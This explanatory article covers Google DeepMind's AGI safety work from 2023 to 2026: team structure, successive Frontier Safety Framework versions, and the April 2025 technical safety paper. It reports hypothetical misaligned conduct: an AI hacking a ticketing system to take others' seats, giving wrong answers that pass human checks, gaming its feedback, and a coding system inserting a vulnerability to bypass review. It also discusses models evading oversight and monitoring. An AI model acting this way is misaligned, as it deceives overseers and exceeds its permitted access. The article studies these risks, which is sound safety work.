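# AGI safety at Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

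## Who was responsible for AGI safety after DeepMind and Google Brain merged?

Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, develops the Gemini models, which power Google's chatbot and parts of its search engine. It has long aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and said it could arrive within the coming years. AGI safety is the effort to keep such systems from causing severe harm. The main group working on it at Google DeepMind is the AGI Safety and Alignment team, led by Rohin Shah. The team shares responsibility with teams that make current products safe, two internal councils and, increasingly, other parts of Google.

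Most of the company's plans concern two routes to severe harm. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, for example by having it help with a cyberattack. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Dragan and colleagues gave a small example of how a system's goal can differ from its user's: someone asks an AI system for cinema tickets, and it hacks the ticketing system to take seats that other people already hold. The most extreme risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of damage from which humanity could never recover. Shah's team describes its subject as existential risk from AI, whereas many of its colleagues work on problems such as bias and harmful content.

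### The merger of April 2023

Until 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had two large AI research groups. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, had built AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Brain, a team within Google Research, had developed TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Google's researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The two groups ran their projects separately and had reportedly been at odds (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023).

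On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that DeepMind and Google Brain would merge into one unit. In a message to staff that Google published, Pichai argued that combining their talent and backing it with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff in a note that Google DeepMind (2023) released the same day that the new unit needed greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. Both men also wrote of building AI safely and responsibly, but neither explained how the merger would help with that.

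In *Playing catch up in A.I*, reporters Alba and Love (2023) called the merger Alphabet's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. They added that Google employees had accused the company of compromising on misinformation and other harms in its hurry to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind and reported to Pichai. Dean's first task was a series of models that handle several kinds of data, which became Gemini. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer oversee large teams, so authority over the staff lay with Hassabis. That arrangement lasted until August 2026, when Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair, that Koray Kavukcuoglu,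 the chief technology officer, would run the laboratory, and that Dean was leaving to start a new company.

DeepMind, which had had an AGI safety team since 2016, brought most of the AGI safety research to the merger. Its *We want AI to benefit the world* divided the technical work into specification (stating correctly what a system should do), robustness (keeping it safe in unexpected conditions) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Two groups did much of this research before the merger. The Alignment team studied how to avoid an AI system that knowingly acts against its designers' wishes, and the Scalable Alignment team worked on making very capable systems do what people want even when people struggle to tell what that is. Google Brain published less about AGI, although several of its researchers co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential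 list of practical research problems.

Some outside observers asked in April 2023 whether the merged company would sideline DeepMind's safety researchers. Pichai and Hassabis did not mention these researchers in their notes. Nothing public shows that the merger changed DeepMind's safety research. The Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams later evolved into the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which grew in 2023 and again in 2024, but that growth could as easily have come from the general boom in AI as from the merger. Google's Responsible AI group, which had a different and broader remit, stayed in Google Research in 2023. It moved to Google DeepMind in April 2024 as part of a reorganisation that Pichai described in *Building for our AI future*.

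### The organisation in August 2024

In February 2024, ten months after the merger, Google DeepMind announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, the first public sign of a new structure for safety. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported that it brought existing teams together and was hiring. Its remit ranged from faults in current Gemini models, such as the false content they could produce, to the safety of AGI.

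Anca Dragan, a former researcher at the self-driving car company Waymo, took charge while remaining a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Dragan told TechCrunch that the aim was for models to understand human preferences better, "to know what they don't know", and to withstand attacks.

By August 2024 the AI Safety and Alignment organisation had three parts. One was the similarly named AGI Safety and Alignment team, which had two branches.

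| Group | Place in the organisation | Work in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Alignment | Branch of the AGI Safety and Alignment team | Research on keeping very capable systems aligned, including amplified oversight (using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge unaided) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers) |
| Frontier Safety | Branch of the AGI Safety and Alignment team | The Frontier Safety Framework, Google's protocol for dangerous capabilities in its strongest models, and the tests for those capabilities |
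| Gemini Safety | Separate team under Dragan | Safety training for the current Gemini models, and automated attacks on them to find weaknesses |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Separate team under Dragan | Alignment methods that take account of differing values and viewpoints |

AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety were separate because they addressed different questions. Frontier Safety asked whether a given model was yet capable of catastrophic harm, and what Google should do if it was. Its early work dealt mainly with misuse. AGI Alignment looked for ways to train and check systems so that they would not act against their developers' intent once they were capable of such harm. Interpretability served both, since a method for reading a model's internal workings could help to test and align it.

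Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the AGI Safety and Alignment team. Dragan headed the whole organisation, and Shah led the technical research. Researchers mostly chose their own projects, provided they could persuade Shah that the work had a plausible path to reducing risk and could find enough collaborators. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. In early 2025 Shah estimated that he had roughly half of the influence over the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up. Dafoe also ran a team that worked on AI governance, the rules and institutions around the technology. The company has published little about how Orr's duties differed from those of the other three.

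Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, was the team's executive sponsor. The team never said what this involved, but in large companies an executive sponsor is usually a senior figure who supports a group's work and argues for it among other executives, without managing it day to day. Shah recalled that a quick approval from Hassabis and Legg would not have been enough to publish the Frontier Safety Framework, because it applied to all of Google and needed agreement from many people outside Google DeepMind. Shah also conceded that not all of those people took AGI safety seriously, and that more immediate business could take priority over it.

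The team was small for a job on that scale. In August 2024, Shah estimated that it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. That range excluded staff who worked on the safety of current products or on models' resistance to attack. By one way of counting, which Shah called arbitrary, the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. At those rates, it nearly doubled in about twenty months, from a starting size of perhaps 16 to 26 people. In early 2025, Shah said that people were by far the team's scarcest resource and that a lack of computing power was not holding up any of its projects.

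### The two councils

Google DeepMind had two review bodies in addition to its research teams. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council has a broader brief. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired it in April 2025, when Dragan and colleagues described it as the company's internal review group. The councils work together to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI Principles, and they advise research and product teams.

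The councils recommend, evaluate and advise, but the company has not said publicly that either can stop a release. Launches can still be stopped on safety grounds. Shah told Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* in an interview recorded in December 2025 that the company tests each model before launch for present-day harms, such as a willingness to help write a suicide note or to incite violence. "If the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model," Shah said. Shah did not say who makes that decision or whether the company had ever withheld a model for this reason.

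DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was preparing to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. This would place the team further from the people who build the models and closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raised a concern about access, which reviewers need in order to examine models before release. The DIGITIMES headline calls the group an AI safety team, but the description "responsibility team" fits King's area of the company better than Shah's.

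### AGI safety and product safety

When the team summarised its work in August 2024, one reader objected to its choice of problems. The reader wanted the team's core activities to include practical safety work on current models, meaning finding attacks that succeed today, training models to resist them, and repeating the process as new attacks appear. A company laboratory is well placed to do this because it can see the whole system around a model, inspect the model's internals, and use far more computing power than a university has. Most people use models from a handful of companies, so a weakness in one of those models affects many users.

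Shah answered that Google DeepMind did plenty of this work, mostly in other teams such as Gemini Safety. Outsiders saw little of it because putting known techniques into practice is largely operational and rarely yields a paper. The division between the teams was also not strict, since several AGI safety projects aimed at methods the company could test immediately.

But Shah rejected the main point, arguing that most of the work of making a product safe has little bearing on the problems AGI safety researchers care about, especially misalignment. He guessed that working only on current products would slow the team's research by around a factor of ten. He still thought some practical work was worth doing, because it exposes problems that nobody would have thought of and gives researchers practice for when they have to put their methods into real systems. Shah offered no measurement to support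 the factor of ten, and he limited the argument to a period in which models were "still not that capable".

That period was ending by the time of the interview with Wiblin. Shah now said that the team mostly knew what it needed to do and that the hard part was getting it into Gemini. A single set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages, following instructions and safety. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they cannot solve every problem. The team had begun to look for more software engineers, and for people content to use an obvious measure when a cleverer one might make a better paper.

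In August 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment team did much of the company's frontier safety work itself. By July 2026 that work was spread across a very large number of teams at Google, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Shah's team contributed research and carried out risk assessments with partner teams. More people now work on severe risks than a group of 30 to 50 could supply, but it is also harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for a particular safeguard.

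The change in alignment research bore more directly on the 2024 dispute. The team had previously avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed like poor analogies for future risks. It now has a line of work called Deep Alignment, whose researchers pick projects that seem likely to carry over to later systems, then work with the Gemini teams to build the results into the models Google releases. Shah and Farquhar argued that today's models probably resemble the systems that will speed up AI research, so progress on aligning them has a good chance of transferring. Choices made now may also affect how well later models can be aligned. And if AI progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini model could itself be driving AI research, and would then be the model the team needs to align.

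## What did the Frontier Safety Framework require, and how did it change?

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's protocol for dangerous capabilities. Google issued version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted similar documents before Google did. All three companies followed an approach called responsible capability scaling, in which a developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and strengthens its safeguards as its models get closer to them.

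### How version 1.0 worked

Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of capability at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. To set one, the company picks a high-risk domain, works out the main paths by which a model could cause harm there, and identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. In biology, for example, amateurs do not know how to obtain or use many dangerous agents. A model could cause harm by supplying that knowledge, so the level is set at the point where a model can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

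Version 1.0 had seven levels in four domains.

| Domain | Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Amateur enablement 1 | Significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Expert enablement 1 | Significantly help someone with a PhD or more to develop new biological threats |
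| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure |
| Machine learning research | Level 1 | Significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research | Level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

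All seven thresholds concerned misuse, and Google listed misaligned AI as future work. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the risks were beyond the capabilities of models at the time, and aimed to have the Framework fully in place by early 2025. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the thresholds were very high. He called the autonomy level "a five alarm fire" and compared it to the point at which OpenAI's framework would stop training. High thresholds are less worrying if a company notices early that a model is approaching one, and Google relied on early warning evaluations to do this.

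Google aimed to run these tests every time a model's effective compute grew six-fold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, which achieve the same performance with less computing power. If a new model uses 3 times the computing power of the last one tested and its training method is 2 times as efficient, its effective compute is 3 × 2 = 6 times as large, so new tests are due. Google estimated that a six-fold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times the size. This fits a common rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer increases both equally, six times the compute gives a model √6, or about 2.45, times the size.

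The alert threshold has to sit below the critical level because models are tested only once per sixfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model would reach a Critical Capability Level at 600 units of effective compute, and the alert went off only there. A test at 200 units would not set it off, and by the next test, at 1,200 units, the model would be far past the level. The alert therefore has to go off for any model within a factor of six of the level, which here means from 100 units upwards. A model tested at 90 units would not set off the alert, but its next test, at 540 units, would do so before the model reached 600.

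This works only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. A model whose abilities jumped between two tests could cross the whole buffer unnoticed. Mowshowitz saw this weakness in all three companies' frameworks, and argued that the wider the gaps between tests, the more a company relied on this assumption. Anthropic planned to test at every four-fold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI at every two-fold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google twice, although Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would test so often.

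When a model reached an alert threshold, Google would draw up a response plan that took account of the test results and the intended deployment. Version 1.0 offered two scales of safeguards for these plans. One scale, security levels 0 to 4, was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief could remove any safeguards built into the model. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. At level 4, almost nobody could access the weights, and specialised hardware would protect them even from well-funded attackers.

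Deployment levels, from 0 to 3, limited what users could get from a model that Google still controlled. Level 0 meant general safety training and filters, and level 1 added safeguards aimed at the particular capability. At level 2, Google had to show before release that the safeguards met a set target and have a red team (people who try to break them) check this. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could reach the capability, which Google called an open research problem.

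### Aims and commitments

Version 1.0 did not specify which of these security and deployment levels Google would apply for each of the seven dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur attack a power grid. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety policies, made this a central criticism in May 2024. The document described what Google aimed to do and never used the word "commit". Stein-Perlman found the plans for testing reasonable but argued that the rest was too imprecise for Google to commit to, because no test result required a particular safeguard. Mowshowitz agreed that the mitigation plan was missing.

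The AGI Safety and Alignment team replied in August 2024. It accepted that the Framework contained no commitments and explained that the science was young and good practice would change. The team argued that what ultimately mattered was whether the work got done. It pointed out that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and published the results, and it considered those results enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. The team also said that matching safeguards to capability levels was a high priority for later versions of the Framework.

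The reply answers any suspicion that Google was not testing its models, but it does less to answer Stein-Perlman's main point. Tests that find no extreme risk do not show what a company will do when a test finds one. A prior commitment is most useful at that moment, because safeguards become expensive and rivals may be about to release their own models.

### Version 2.0: safeguards matched to capabilities

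Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a recommended security level for each dangerous capability, using a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommended level 2 for models that reached the capability thresholds for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, level 3 for models that substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

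Google reasoned that the poorly resourced groups who would gain most from a model's help with a CBRN attack were unlikely to be able to steal its weights. A stolen model that could do AI research was a greater danger, because its new owner could use it to build even more capable systems. The recommendation for weapons and cyberattacks was still modest by the standard of version 1.0, which described the first step above ordinary practice as roughly RAND level 3. Google added that its actual security might often exceed the recommended minimum.

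These were recommendations to the whole industry, and Google wrote that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called security a collective-action problem, since one company's precautions do little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another. That is a good argument for common standards, but Google's condition was vague because Google did not say how many companies had to take part or which safeguards it might drop if they did not.

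Google now required a safety case for every misuse level that a model had reached, whereas version 1.0 had required one only at deployment level 2. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. A corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before general release. The rule still did not cover releases to a restricted set of users.

Google widened the biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but dropped the separate level for helping experts develop new biological threats. It also dropped the autonomy domain and moved most of that domain's more advanced risks to a new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. A model reached the first of the section's two levels when it had enough situational awareness, and enough ability to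 evade basic oversight, that Google could not rule out its significantly undermining human control. The remedy was automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model reached the second level when this monitoring was no longer enough, and Google was still researching remedies for that level.

Google planned to build safety cases here too. It would first argue that a model was not capable of undermining control. Once that argument no longer held, Google would have to show that the monitor could catch a model trying to do so. It would test this with control evaluations, in which a red team attacks the safeguards.

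The revised framework dropped the six-fold and three-month testing intervals. Google now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and might test more often or move an alert threshold if progress became too fast for the safety buffer. Google's announcement did not mention the change. The new wording let Google adapt to faster progress, but outsiders no longer had the figure they needed to check whether the buffer was wide enough.

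### Version 3.0: manipulation, internal use and rival models

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google would assess each new frontier model for its first external release, and assess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.0 also required a safety case before any external release of a model at a critical level, including restricted releases, which had previously been exempt.

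A new level covered harmful manipulation, which Mowshowitz had called the obvious omission from version 1.0. A model reached this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google labelled the level exploratory and recommended only RAND level 2 security, because it argued that this kind of harm develops slowly and society can defend itself.

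Google also redefined the CBRN and cyber levels in terms of "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. One cyber level in version 2.0 had instead covered models that cut the cost of a major attack about ten-fold compared with 2024 technology. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the sharper definitions identified the threats that most needed strict governance. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than the cost of an attack, but harder to measure. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios as highly uncertain.

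The strictest addition in version 3.0 was a requirement for a safety case before any large-scale internal deployment of a model that had reached a capability level for AI research. Such a model could do damage without being released to the public, because it could help build its successors and work on Google's own systems. Stein-Perlman had complained that version 1.0 did not specify whether "deployment" included internal use.

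Another change made it easier to release models. When deciding whether a misuse risk was acceptable, Google could now consider the safeguards on other companies' models. If a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release would probably add little risk, since a determined attacker would use the rival's model instead. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful company's safeguards would become the standard for all of them.

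Google loosened its security recommendations in a similar way. Version 2.0 had allowed lower security if, for example, a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 required only that comparable public models have weaker security.

Version 3.0 expanded the Framework's approach to misalignment at the levels for AI research, where safety cases now had to consider whether a model might be misaligned. Flynn and colleagues presented the whole version as an expansion of that approach, but Google called the separate misalignment section "illustrative only" and gave it no criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. Google had called automated monitoring an effective remedy in version 2.0, but now described it as "one possible mitigation".

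### Version 3.1: an earlier tier of warnings

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the risk of significant but not severe harm. One covers smaller-scale CBRN attacks. A Tracked Capability Level marks a danger in itself and calls for its own proportionate safeguards, whereas an alert threshold warns that a model is approaching a critical level.

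The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, made the rules on misalignment somewhat more binding again. Its definition is almost word for word that of the first deceptive alignment level from 2025, but Google must now periodically assess the risk from a model that reaches it, including the model's high-risk uses inside the company, and must add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. Google did not explain why a model that might significantly undermine human control belonged in the tier for less than severe harm. It also removed the second deceptive alignment level, which covered models that monitoring cannot contain.

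Security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation levels rose to a new "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, through measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The reviewer welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security but objected that Google had not explained how significant harm differed from severe harm. The reviewer also found the stealth level too vague, although it was arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The new governance section seemed thin to the reviewer because Google did not say who could block a deployment or what would happen if internal teams disagreed. Google had been clearer about this in version 2.0, which named three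 councils that might approve response plans, whereas the three-sentence section in version 3.1 names none.

Some smaller edits gave Google more discretion. A later version of a model now needs a full assessment only if it has materially greater capabilities and Google believes they could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. Google may also wait until a model reaches a capability level before choosing specific safeguards, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is realistic, but it is in tension with the Framework's stated purpose of preparing safeguards in advance.

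### Halting development

The clause on halting development and the first threshold for AI that speeds up AI research both changed in every version up to 3.0.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | First level for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Google "would" pause deployment or development, or add other protocols | Could significantly accelerate research, e.g. triple the pace of algorithmic progress |
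| 2.0 | The response plan "may involve" a pause | Can accelerate, or has accelerated, AI progress substantially, e.g. to twice the 2020–2024 rate |
| 3.0 | No mention of a pause; example conditions for continuing | Has accelerated AI progress substantially from historical rates |
| 3.1 | No mention of a pause; similar conditions, no longer presented as examples | Unchanged |

Version 1.0 let Google use protocols other than a pause, such as more precise tests, provided that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security and Google deployed no such model without appropriate safeguards. This was weaker than the promise to halt that Mowshowitz took it to be. Version 2.0 removed the two conditions from the clause and made the pause one option among others.

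Version 3.0 replaced the clause with conditions under which Google would consider further development acceptable. Google can continue developing a model that has reached a critical level if its security meets the recommended level, or if Google judges its security adequate for some other reason, such as matching the security of similar models elsewhere. Safeguards against misuse are a condition for external release only, so Google can keep training a model that has reached a misuse level before it has any working safeguards.

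There is a case for this, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, but the case is weaker for a model that might itself cause harm. Version 3.0 requires safeguards before Google puts such a model into large-scale internal use, but not before Google trains it further. Between 2024 and 2025, the rules on stopping development became looser while the rules on release became stricter.

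### AI that speeds up AI research

The earlier three-fold threshold concerned progress in algorithms alone, while the two-fold threshold in version 2.0 concerned AI progress as a whole, which also comes from greater computing power. The lower figure is therefore not necessarily stricter. If algorithms and computing power each supplied half of all progress, tripling the algorithmic half and leaving the other unchanged would double the overall rate (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), making the two thresholds equivalent.

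Version 3.0 loosened the threshold in two ways. It removed the number and the baseline years, leaving Google to decide what counts as substantial. It also changed the test from what a model could do to what it had already done, so a model that could greatly accelerate research does not reach the level until someone has used it that way. Any earlier warning therefore has to come from the alert threshold, which Google may base on evidence about its own research progress as well as on test scores. Google reasoned that outsiders were unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it did, so its own experience was a good guide.

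The cost condition for the higher level, automating AI research, became easier for a model to meet. In 2024 a model had to do the work at a fraction of the cost of human labour. From version 2.0 it only had to be competitive on cost with people using AI tools, and from version 3.0 it had to cost about the same overall. The scope also changed from the whole research pipeline to the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities. This change would let a model reach the level much sooner if "any team" means a single team, but would make little difference if it means every team.

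Google DeepMind has since applied the new wording in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

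## How did the April 2025 paper propose to prevent severe harm, and what did critics say?

The Frontier Safety Framework covers what Google does when a model becomes dangerous. On 2 April 2025, Shah, Irpan and 28 colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a broader plan for building AGI that avoids severe harm. They called the 145-page paper a roadmap rather than a solution because many of the research problems were still open. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar still considered it the best place to read their team's overall vision.

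### Acting before the evidence arrives

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for harm, and adds safeguards against the problems that appear. Rules that come too early can do more harm than good. The paper gives the example of airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

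Waiting for problems to appear before fixing them fails for severe harm, meaning an incident that significantly harms humanity, because the first problem observed might be the catastrophe itself. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* placed a fatal self-driving car crash below the threshold for severe harm and human extinction above it, but said society should judge the cases in between.

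Acting early creates what DeepMind's researchers call an evidence dilemma. Precautions have to come before there is clear evidence of the danger, so some will turn out to be useless or even counterproductive. The researchers compromise by working now on risks from capabilities they can foresee and postponing the rest. They postponed work on superintelligence, on AI systems that edit their own weights, and on goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns in use. Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised their openness about this but suspected that they were already wrong to treat goal drift as a distant problem.

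### Five assumptions about AI progress

Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions about how AI will develop in order to decide which risks are foreseeable. They expect developers to keep building the strongest models as they do now, by applying more computing power and data, and better algorithms, to learning and search. Most of the plan therefore consists of methods that fit into existing ways of training models. If progress stalled, many of these methods would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a different kind of AI replaced current models, the team would have to rethink much of the plan.

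In the April 2025 paper, Google DeepMind's researchers also see no reason for AI to stop improving at human level. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. That gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8% against a human with that record rating. People cannot reliably judge the work of a system so far ahead of them, so the paper proposes using AI to help supervise AI.

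The authors found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, though they were highly uncertain. By powerful AI they meant a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a higher bar than Google DeepMind's public definition of AGI. Because it might come soon, they wanted an "anytime" plan that Google could put into practice quickly whenever necessary. Such a plan favours methods that work on today's models over basic research that might take many years but offer stronger guarantees. Mowshowitz thought it would be a major mistake for the whole field to give up on such research, and saw Google as a good place for it.

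Progress might also accelerate, because AI systems that do AI research could produce better systems, which would then do the research faster. People would have little time to notice and fix new problems, so AI would have to do part of the safety work.

The plan depends most heavily on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not increase suddenly without a matching increase in computing power, data or research effort. This assumption is compatible with very fast progress. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of research in one year, capabilities would rise sharply in that year, but the rise would still match the research effort.

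Continuity allows Google to test its methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. Without it, safeguards would have to work from the start against systems of any capability. Shah and colleagues supported the assumption with evidence from benchmarks. In a 2024 analysis, Owen could predict average scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with an error of up to 20 percentage points. Individual skills are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step, and the two they described involved roughly ten times as much computing power or more. They also acknowledged that someone outside the company could discover a technique that needs few resources and greatly improves a model already in public use, which would give users capabilities that nobody had tested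 for safety.

### Four areas of risk

The paper sorts risks by their cause, because different causes call for different remedies. An example of misuse is a hacker using an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. An example of misalignment is a system that gives answers it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. The paper uses "knows" broadly, to cover anything in the model or its training that could in principle predict the harm, including a bias that the model cannot put into words.

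A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. For instance, AI systems might take over political and economic responsibilities one by one until humanity had lost control.

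The paper leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. It notes two exceptions, military uses and research that accidentally produces a dangerous technology. It also leaves out structural risks because each needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot create alone.

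Mowshowitz described the four areas as a classification by fault and thought it missed some harms that are nobody's fault. One person might defer to an AI system a little more each year and end up worse off, without any misuse, misalignment or identifiable mistake.

### Blocking misuse

Google carries out its misuse strategy through the tests and safeguards of the Frontier Safety Framework. It can also allow only vetted users to access a dangerous model. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the red team that tests these safeguards, so Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. They also proposed using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching weaknesses in power utilities' software.

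### Training an aligned model

The strategy against misalignment has two lines of defence. The first, which most of the new ideas concern, is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. Training can go wrong through specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the feedback it receives. For example, if human raters reward answers that merely look right, the system can learn to produce convincing errors.

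Amplified oversight is meant to prevent this by improving the feedback. Shah and colleagues said the feedback should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. They planned to focus on debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge.

A company might ask an AI system for a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need so long to check it that rating even one draft would cost too much. In a debate, a second copy of the system searches the draft for flaws. It might point to a clause that lets a supplier raise prices, although the company had asked for fixed prices. The first copy could reply that a later clause forbids any increase, and the second could dispute that reading. The judge reads only the disputed lines and decides which copy is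 right. Because training rewards the winner, the first copy learns to avoid flaws that its opponent could expose, and the second learns to find real flaws because it loses when it raises false alarms.

The judge has to follow only one of many possible lines of argument. If every claim rests on ten others and the debate goes six steps deep, there are a million possible lines. The debaters have to be ready for all of them, because either side may attack at any point. In the mathematical theory of debate, a judge who can do only fairly quick computations can settle any problem in a much larger class, called PSPACE, if both debaters play as well as possible.

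Debate works only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which is not always the case. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts so that neither side knows which part is wrong, and the honest debater can then only guess where to attack. Shah and Farquhar reported progress on this problem with a new version called prover-estimator debate. In this version, the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of picking one to attack. The dishonest debater must then show which estimate is unreasonable, but cannot, because the way they split the claim keeps them from knowing which part is wrong.

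Once developers have good feedback, they must use it to guide the model's behaviour. Running a debate on every training example would take too many resources, so developers can train another model to imitate the judgments and score many more outputs. Shah and colleagues also wanted each judgment to carry more information. A choice between two answers gives about one bit, however long the judge spends on it, whereas a written critique can explain what was wrong.

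Even perfect feedback on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations. A system can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The paper describes a coding system that earns a reward for each change to a program that its developers put into use. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. The difference hardly shows at first, but once the system has more permissions and less supervision, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it bypass review altogether. In robust training, developers search for situations that would expose such a difference and train the model on them. The authors were unsure whether this search would ever produce a reliable model or would only fix one kind of failure after another.

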